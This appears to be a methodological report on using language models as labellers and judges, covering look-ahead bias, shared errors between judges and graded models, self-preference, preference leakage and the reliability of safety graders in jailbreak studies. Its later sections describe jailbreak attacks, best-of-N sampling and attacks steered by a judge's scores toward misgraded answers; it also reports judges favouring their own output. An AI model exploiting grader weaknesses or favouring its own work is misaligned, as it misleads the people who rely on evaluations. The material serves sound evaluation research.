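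Another approach is to use models trained only on text that predates what they label. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a series of models from scratch, each on text up to a certain year. It scored each year's headlines with the model whose data ended the year before, and again with the latest model, trained on data up to 2024. The difference between the two scores isolates the effect of the later data, and the paper found that this effect inflated how well the labels appeared to predict returns.

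A model's knowledge of later events does not always inflate its measured performance. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, compared GPT-3.5's labels for headlines with and without company names. In the period covered by the training data, trading on the anonymous headlines earned more, contrary to their expectation that the names would help. Apparently GPT-3.5's information about a company interfered with its labelling of the news in the headline, especially for large companies, about which it presumably had more information. For headlines from after the training period, the difference was no longer significant.

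Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, give another reason not to assume that hindsight is always the main source of error. They related the sentiment of company news to the next month's returns with 12 combinations of model and prompt. All 12 estimates, from 0.083 to 0.226, were lower than the corrected estimate of 0.312 they obtained with the help of human labels, which they attribute mainly to noise in the models' labels. The corrected estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.61. They also warn that a stronger LLM cannot replace the human labellers here, because if it learned the same outcomes in training, its labels contain the same error.

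The problem also arises outside finance. Suppose a historian has an LLM rate how evasive politicians were in old interviews, then tests whether the evasive ones were more likely to face corruption charges later. For famous cases, the model's training data includes who was charged. Removing names may not hide a politician's identity if the interview mentions a well-known event, and it can remove context needed for an accurate label.

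### Questions to ask before labelling

For example, a team might plan to have an LLM rate how hostile parliamentary speeches are towards immigrants, and then compare parties over 20 years. The team can answer most of these questions in an afternoon, with a few dozen speeches and no human labels.

- Apart from hostility, how do the parties' speeches differ? One party's members might speak more briefly, use more regional expressions or quote opponents more often. Each difference is a possible source of unequal error rates.
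- Could a reader guess the party from the speech? If so, the LLM probably can too. The codebook should state whether an annotator may use that knowledge, and the human coders should see exactly what the LLM sees.
- What does the model take "hostile" to mean? The team can have it write a definition before showing it the codebook. If the two definitions differ over something that one party does more than the others, such as sarcasm, the codebook needs an explicit rule and examples, and the team should not assume that these will be enough.
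- How does the model handle the harshest speeches? A trial run on a few from each party will show whether it refuses some of them or retreats to a neutral label, and whether it does so more for one party.
- What does the model remember about the speakers? Given only a name and a date, it may recall that a member later joined a far-right party or lost a seat over a racist remark.
- Will one version of one model, with one prompt, label all 20 years? If the provider withdraws the model halfway, the team should relabel the earlier speeches with the new one.
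- Which way would each suspected error push the result? If the team expects to find that the far-right party is the most hostile, and the party's name alone makes the model's labels harsher, then finding what it expected is weak evidence. An error that makes that party look milder would have the opposite effect, and a gap that appeared in spite of it would be more convincing. The team should write its answer down before it sees any labels, because afterwards it will be tempted to worry only about the errors that spoil its hypothesis.

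## Checking whether a judge shares mistakes with the models it grades

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgment of what is correct. If it would have made the same mistake as the graded model, it marks that mistake as correct. Its error rate therefore depends on how similar the two models are, and even an accurate judge can overrate models that resemble it.

This can happen without favouritism. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* points out that evaluating an answer implicitly means answering the question yourself and comparing the two answers. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, just as one person answering twice will agree with themselves more often than two different people will agree with each other.

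Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. It grades two models, one related to it and one unrelated, that each get 600 questions right. Of the 200 questions the judge gets wrong, each model gets 50 right and 150 wrong. The related model picks the judge's wrong answer on 120 of its 150, and the unrelated model does so on 60.

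| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked correct | 550 | 550 |
| Wrong answers marked correct | 120 | 60 |
| Score from the judge | 67% | 61% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The judge passes 92% of each model's correct answers, but it also passes 30% of the related model's wrong answers and only 15% of the unrelated model's. This differential error creates a 6-point gap between the scores of two equally good models.

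### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from a leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, compared with the 13% expected if models picked wrong options at random. On HELM it was 60%, compared with an expected 33%.

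Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. This doesn't matter for grading, since the judge marks a shared mistake as correct whatever caused it.

Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy also mattered after adjusting for these factors. By the regression estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 5 points more often than an average pair on Hugging Face, and 13.5 points more often on HELM. On HELM, picking a highly accurate judge therefore increases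 shared error much more than picking one from another company reduces it.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

The researchers then took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and to underrate more accurate ones. The underrating would happen even without shared error. A model that answered every question correctly would get a score equal to the judge's accuracy, because the judge would mark it wrong on every question the judge had missed. The overrating is better evidence of shared error. If errors were independent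 and each question had four options, the two 60% models in the example would score only about 51%.

When a developer's new model is better than the judge, both effects lead the judge to understate the developer's progress. The new model looks worse than it is, and older, weaker models look better than they are.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

In practice, a judge usually reads an explanation as well as a final answer, and may notice an error it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity between the judge and the model it grades still affects scores in that setting. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not rise with accuracy alone, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent.

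Their measure is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, and takes three steps:

1. Observed agreement: for each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, add the products, and average the totals over all questions. If only the chosen answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1.
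2. Chance agreement: let *a* and *b* be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. With *k* options per question, independent models would agree at a rate of *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1). The first term is agreement on correct answers. The second is agreement on wrong answers, if each model spreads them evenly over the wrong options.
3. CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

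A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and the maximum is 1. In the example above, with four options, chance agreement is about 0.51. The related model agrees with the judge on 67% of questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.33. The unrelated model agrees on 61%, which gives 0.21. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which suits this purpose because a judge is less likely to pass a mistake it would not have made.

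Goel and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects, and chose 8,707 questions that still make sense without answer options. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's true accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

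The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, since weak models resemble capable judges less and also deserve lower scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and was significant for all nine judges. It was 0.35 to 0.45 for the three judges with at least 70 billion parameters, so larger judges may be less affected.

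In one case the effect reversed a ranking, placing a weaker model from the judge's own family above a stronger one from another company. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%. Their true accuracies on the multiple-choice version of the test were 41% and 51%. The judge graded the free-text version, which is a different test, so its exact error is uncertain.

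Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Similar models might also write in a style the judge rates highly. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives some support to the shared-mistakes explanation. It measured which models failed together on MMLU-Pro and found that judges over-endorsed answers from models with which they shared more failures. On a separate mathematics test, those measurements also captured more of the over-endorsement than conventional measures of overall similarity did.

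### When the judge grades its own answers

A judge that grades its own output is grading the model most similar to it. Researchers call it self-preference when the judge favours that output. *Manipulating self preference in LLMs*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes earlier findings that GPT-4 rated its own answers above rival models' answers, and that models better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more.

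But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. A strong model that picks its own answer 70% of the time might be right every time, and we can't tell from the win rate alone.

One way to separate merit from bias is to use tasks with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often judges preferred their own answers when those answers were objectively worse, on tasks that included programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about two thirds of those cases. These errors aren't necessarily favouritism, because a model that fails a problem will probably also have trouble judging other answers to it.

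*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a baseline for measuring self-preference. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

The baseline isolates favouritism, but anyone comparing models also needs to know about shared mistakes. If a judge passes its own wrong answers as often as a related model's, the baseline shows no self-preference, yet the judge and the related model could both still outscore an equally accurate, unrelated model. The two problems need different remedies, because hiding who wrote an answer can help with favouritism but can't stop a judge from passing a mistake it would make itself.

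*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of authorship by having judges rate selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference and slightly favoured selections they had not made. Among selections matched for quality, judges gave higher scores to those labelled "self" and lower scores to those labelled "other", whichever model had made them. Removing such labels takes little effort and has few drawbacks.

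Open-ended requests usually have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other LLMs as "gold" judges whose scores stand in for true quality. This works only if the gold judges don't share the tested judge's errors. If the gold judges and the tested judge all overrate confident answers, the measure will not detect that bias.

### Does self-preference fade in stronger models?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference using answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models,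 seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a preference for its own answer only if the model chose it both times. They then subtracted how often the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. The bias also differed between versions of the same model, from about 2 points for an earlier DeepSeek-V3 to 23 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The quality of a model's answers did not predict its bias.

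The individual figures are less certain than they look, for three reasons:

- The answers are "equal" only according to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these two overrated Claude's answers, Claude would be right to prefer the alternatives. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification in about 80% of cases, which the researchers had deliberately chosen to be difficult.
- The baseline does not remove a general preference for a style, as Yang and colleagues intend. It counts each outside pair in both directions, so a preference for long answers cancels out. A judge that rates long answers highly and also writes long answers will still appear to favour itself.
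- Some results conflict. A reasoning version of Qwen3 has an overall bias of 12 points, but a bias of at least 34 points in each of the three task types that make up 86% of the requests.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

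The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The twenty biases that Yang and colleagues report average under 2 percentage points because the positive and negative ones nearly cancel out. Particular models can have large biases even when favouritism is slight on average, and a researcher who uses one judge has to deal with that judge's bias, not the average. The tasks also differ, since practical requests and stories call for different judgements.

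Neither study gives reason to assume that upgrading to a more capable judge will remove self-preference, though the twenty models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of four highly biased judges by 31.5% on average by prompting them to compare answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, before reaching a verdict.

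### Judging a model trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one. This student model can pick up the stronger model's style and some of its mistakes. If the stronger model later acts as judge, it may overrate the student, a problem that *Preference Leakage* (2025) named and measured. In the paper's main experiment, each judge favoured its own student. The bias was larger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was especially hard to detect in subjective questions.

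The problem can also arise when another model wrote the training data, if that model and the judge belong to the same family or one descends from the other, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Excluding the judge's developer from a leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, and outsiders often can't check for the problem because most developers don't disclose their training data.

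A team that trains its own model knows where the training data came from. Suppose it trains a small model on answers written by GPT-5, then asks GPT-5 whether the new version is better than the old one. Only the new version has learned GPT-5's style, so its score could rise even if its answers are no more accurate. The team should use a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the training data, or have people grade a sample of answers from both versions.

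### Are models' errors still converging?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern.

A higher correlation does not have to mean more shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that each decide whether a set of claims is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

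*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If both models are wrong 30% of the time and *r* is 0.2, they both accept about 13% of the false claims. If both are wrong 10% of the time and *r* is 0.5, they both accept 5.5%. The more accurate pair shares fewer mistakes overall, but its second model misses 55% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 44% in the other pair. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that models improve in this way, losing their individual errors faster than their shared ones.

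Errors are still correlated across 2026 models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using automatic scoring without an LLM judge. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Pairs from different companies had almost the same averages, 0.46 and 0.38, while pairs from the same company averaged 0.53 and 0.40.

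It is harder to establish whether the correlation is still rising. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that chance-adjusted agreement between pairs of models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models. However, the 2024 models were mostly open and included no frontier models, while the 2026 models were mostly closed. Among frontier models alone, agreement rose from 0.104 in 2025 to 0.222 in 2026, but these figures come from very few pairs. The study also measured agreement in general, not just shared errors, and the models' agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate.

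The correlation between two models' mistakes can depend as much on the task as on the models, so a low correlation on one task is poor evidence that a judge will be independent on another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of other models had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts on 568 questions, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors was 0.74. Forecasting errors tend to correlate when an event surprises everyone, but the usual correlation between human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper.

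Frontier models have probably continued to converge, but the evidence for a trend into 2026 is much weaker than the evidence that their errors are correlated now.

Models from different families can share specific mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models from different families all answered 1900 kJ/mol, following the convention of reporting the quantity per mole. The answer key expected the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ/g. A fifth model from any company would probably have marked their answers correct if it followed the same convention.

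### Testing a judge on its own candidates

Choosing a judge from a different model family, a common precaution, may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unknown quantities, found that errors were not distinguishably more similar within families than across them.

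A judge's accuracy deserves at least as much attention as the correlation between its errors and those of the graded model. Suppose the judge and the model each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation is 0.36. By the formula above, they both accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the judge's error rate to 10% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.3%. Switching to a less accurate judge from another company can therefore increase shared mistakes, even if it lowers the correlation.

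Differences in what two models write are also an unreliable sign that they make different mistakes. Across ten benchmarks, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models whose outputs differed more in meaning did not share fewer failures, after adjusting for capability and for a separate measure of how the models generate text.

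It is better to test the judge directly, using questions with known answers that resemble the real task. The researcher collects answers from every model in the comparison and has the judge grade them without the key or the models' names. The researcher then counts, for each model, how many wrong answers the judge passes and how many correct ones it rejects. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating the error rates of every pair of judge and graded model against true answers. If the judge passes 30% of one model's mistakes and 15% of another's, as in the first example, 50 wrong answers from each model are too few to detect the difference reliably. With 100 from each, the difference would usually be statistically significant.

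Having the judge answer the same questions helps show why it passes wrong answers. If most of the wrong answers it passes match its own, the two models share errors, and the remedy is an answer key or a more accurate judge. If it often passes wrong answers to questions it answers correctly, the graded model's style or persuasive explanations may be misleading it, and a stricter prompt might help.

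The researcher should also read some of the apparent shared mistakes, because the answer key or the scoring program can be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the four models' unanimous answers to six science questions were marked wrong, but two of those answers were correct and differed from the key only in format. Chen had to regrade every answer after finding that an earlier scoring program's figure for Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

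If the judge's errors differ from model to model, each model needs its own correction, and adjusting all the scores by one overall error rate won't make the comparison fair. Adding more judges won't necessarily help, because a mistake that most of them share will survive a majority vote.

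## Checking whether a safety grader holds up across models and attacks

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of its own safety tests on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Some tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help a model would normally refuse. The Claude models generally resisted these less well than OpenAI's o3, but in one scenario they did about as well once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's errors. The grader had apparently marked more of Claude's safe answers as failures than o3's.

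A judge can make this kind of error even if it shares no mistaken beliefs with the model it grades. It has to decide whether an answer gives harmful help, and researchers usually validate it on ordinary answers, where refusals and harmful answers look very different. But refusals vary in length and tone between models, and attacks can distort answers further, into fragments, fiction or nonsense. If a judge relies partly on how an answer looks, its error rates will differ between models and between attacks, which biases the rankings of both.

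### Equal accuracy is not enough

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge nevertheless reports an attack success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The error rates in this table follow from those figures:

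| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The researcher has to compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models, because checking the judge's accuracy or J for each model would not reveal the problem.

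Chouldechova and colleagues found signs of such errors in published studies. One team noticed that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked a certain kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In another study, a judge flagged answers containing only a special marker, such as the one that ends a text, until the researchers filtered them out. Some judges also flag answers whose dangerous-sounding content is invented. An attack that confuses a model may produce more of these answers, and so look more effective without extracting anything harmful. Even so, Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak studies rarely test the judge separately for each model, let alone report the results.

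### The same content in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of answers while keeping their content. They took 100 human-labeled answers, half of them harmful, and had an LLM rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the originals at least 99% of the time. Four open safety classifiers then judged every version. The table compares the original answers with the stories. Its last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

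| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, story | Answers flagged, original | Answers flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 54 | 58 |

With the HarmBench classifier, a model that answers in narrative prose would have a measured attack success rate 16 points lower than one that gives the same content plainly. With Llama Guard 3, its rate would be slightly higher. Bulleted lists slightly improved every judge's accuracy. There were only 50 harmful answers, so the largest increase, 24 points, is a net change of 12 answers. A change of that size is hard to attribute to chance, but WildGuard's increase is less certain because it comes from only five answers.

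General-purpose models are also sensitive to style. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 of them judge which of two answers was safer. One test paired an answer with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology for being unable to respond, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time, and the largest shift in preference the paper reports is 98%. Command R Plus nearly always called it a tie, while the smaller Command R tended to prefer the answer without the apology.

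A second test, closer to a real benchmark, compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. This raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and it shifted the win rate by more than 2 points with nine of the 11 judges. The effect is much smaller than in the first test because the two answers also differ in content, but it is still big enough to change a ranking when two models are close.

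The order of the two answers affected some judges even more, by up to 29 points, but researchers can cancel that bias by showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effect of apologies, because apologising is part of how a model writes. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning had little effect, and no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points.

Validating these judges against human labels would not have revealed their sensitivity to style. The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those that agreed more were not consistently less sensitive to style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why with a hypothetical validation set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that has only learned to spot apologies would do well on that set but fail on a model that apologises and complies anyway, or on one that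 refuses without apologising.

### Why the best of many attempts collects false alarms

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison that gave one attack method a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the second was judged on a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two figures would therefore measure different things even with a perfect judge.

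An imperfect judge adds false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless answers is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has a specificity of 0.99, an attack with one try per request has a measured success rate of 1%, and an attack with 100 tries has a rate of 63%. With 10,000 tries, the measured rate would also be 63% even if the judge wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain requests, so they accumulate more slowly than these figures imply, but more tries still produce more of them.

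Attacks also differ in how they use a judge. Some don't use one, while others generate many answers and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. If harmful answers are rarer than harmless ones the judge misgrades as harmful, the answer kept will usually be harmless. A third kind uses a judge's scores as feedback during the search, which can steer the attack towards answers the judge misgrades.

Using one judge to pick the answer and another to rule on it helps only if they make different mistakes. In a slightly different version of the 392-try experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking with a separate scoring model instead of the final judge lowered the success rate only modestly. The drop may have been small because most of the successes were real. But the scoring model was trained in the same way as the final judge, so the two probably shared many errors.

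### A large audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the outputs of real attacks. The researchers ran 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, against four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They used five methods, including plain requests as a baseline. According to the paper, three of the five do not use a judge, although its description of one of these mentions feedback from a safety judge. Of the remaining two, best-of-N uses a judge to pick from up to 10,000 samples per request, and the other uses a judge's scores as feedback.

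An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened all the outputs, and people labelled only outputs it had flagged. They rated each one from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled outputs, the researchers labelled 2,370 and hired annotators labelled 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

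Only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful, so its precision (the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful) was about 22% in this sample. The paper's text swaps the percentages and gives 78%, but the counts must be right, since the paper also reports that the lowest rating was the most common. Precision was this low even though the labelling rules counted an answer as harmful whenever the model tried to comply, including when its instructions would not have worked.

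The researchers then tested four other judges, the specialised safety classifiers Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 outputs in which half the outputs for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the model being attacked. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

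Moving the threshold at which a judge flags an output did not fix this. For Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To see how these errors affect rankings, the researchers multiplied each attack's measured success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In the example on the paper's first page, best-of-N ranked as the strongest attack before this correction and the weakest after it.

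### How far the audit's results extend

The accuracy figures measure how well the judges do on hard cases. Most attacks fail, and most failures are plain refusals that any judge can recognise. StrongREJECT had already removed nearly all of these refusals, so most of the harmless outputs that remained were ones a judge had mistaken for harmful.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outputs, 500 are harmful, 8,100 are plain refusals and 1,400 are deceptive, meaning they look harmful but are harmless. The screening judge flags 400 of the harmful outputs and all 1,400 deceptive ones, so its precision is 22%, as in the study. A second judge catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of refusals and half of the deceptive outputs. It is right on 90% of all 10,000 outputs, but on only 55% of a sample of flagged outputs that is half harmful and half deceptive, which is barely better than chance.

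The results of Eiras and colleagues fit this explanation. On their 100 original answers, also half harmful, the HarmBench classifier was 83% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 92% accurate. Both judges were in the audit too. Some of the difference may come from the attacks rather than the screening, and the audit can't separate the two.

The audit's warning about inflated success rates still holds despite this objection. In the example, the second judge is right about roughly 90% of outputs, but it flags 300 harmful outputs and 781 harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful outputs is therefore 10.8%, more than twice the true rate of 5%.

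Labelling only flagged outputs can measure the precision of the judge that flagged them, but not how much harm it missed. In the example, nobody would label the 100 harmful outputs that the screening judge passed. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes false alarms but does not add back missed harm, so the corrected rates are too low if the judge misses any. The corrected ranking could also be wrong if the judge misses more harm under one attack than another. A full correction needs both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity.

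Precision depends on the attack as well as the judge. With the same error rates, a judge has lower precision for an attack that rarely succeeds, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. Researchers therefore have to measure precision for each combination of model and attack, and can't reuse a figure from another study.

The correction is also more complicated when a request has many flagged outputs. If each flagged output has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, at least one out of five will be harmful 71% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less when a request keeps triggering the same false alarm.

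The paper's claim that answers don't become more harmful as an attack progresses needs a similar qualification. Human ratings of flagged outputs stayed roughly flat, but an attack could get more and more answers past the model's refusals without changing the average rating of the flagged ones.

The four judges are also specialised classifiers, not 2026 frontier models, and the attacked models are fairly small, so the results may not carry over to a test in which GPT-5.5 or a recent Claude model is the judge. A large general model isn't always the better judge, though. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, from October 2025, small models specialised in applying written safety policies matched OpenAI's reference labels more often than gpt-5-thinking when the models had to apply several policies at once.

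### When all the judges are wrong

For several of the 100 requests in the audit, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that the other three had all misjudged. On these outputs, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% for the three judges whose overall accuracy was 51% to 59%. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed roughly the same.

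Judges that flag most outputs will all be wrong about many of the harmless ones, so the four judges may have made the same mistakes without being confused by the same features. Either way, combining them did not help much, since their average scores still showed no clear correlation with the human ratings.

The paper offers two new datasets in response. One, ReliableBench, consists of the 41 requests out of 100 on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% on all 100 (a caption gives 53%). Some requests probably made the top 41 by luck, so accuracy on new outputs is likely to be below 70%.

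Dropping the hard requests also changes what the benchmark measures. The paper suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If a benchmark leaves out propaganda for that reason, a model that writes it on request can score as well as one that refuses. ReliableBench is useful for comparing attacks on the requests it includes, but a high score on it is not evidence of safety in general.

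The second dataset, JudgeStressTest, contains 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges graded correctly. It is useful for finding a new judge's weaknesses, but its results don't reliably predict how a judge will do on ordinary outputs. Comparing a new judge with the original four on this dataset is also unfair, because the outputs were selected for those judges' failures.

### How well recent judges match people

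Several studies from the second half of 2026 checked stronger judges against human labels, with better results. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful requests in different languages and phrasings, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers. A person labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed closely on whether an answer gave harmful help (Cohen's kappa = 0.86). The paper also reports that the judge was about equally reliable for English, Chinese and mixed-language answers. This is the right check because the paper compares languages, but each group had only 55 to 75 answers.

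*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models understand where cultural norms apply, used GPT-5.5 as the judge. On 200 answers, the judge's kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.72, close to the 0.78 between the two human annotators. For the harmful category, the judge matched the human labels 91% of the time. The tested models' harm rates ranged from 29.0% to 51.2%. Grading errors are unlikely to explain all of that gap unless they are concentrated on a few models, but they could easily change the order of models whose harm rates are a few points apart.

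Human disagreement limits what such a check can show. *ScopeBench* had fairly clear categories, but when two people graded 300 answers to harmful requests in Bengali for *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), their kappa was only 0.59 for safe versus unsafe. It fell to 0.29 when they used four grades that separated partly from fully harmful answers. A Claude judge's kappa with the two people was 0.67 and 0.56. It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but many answers were still in dispute.

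Some requests in a safety benchmark may not be clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published benchmark and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A judge that treats any answer to such requests as harmful would count harmless answers as successful attacks.

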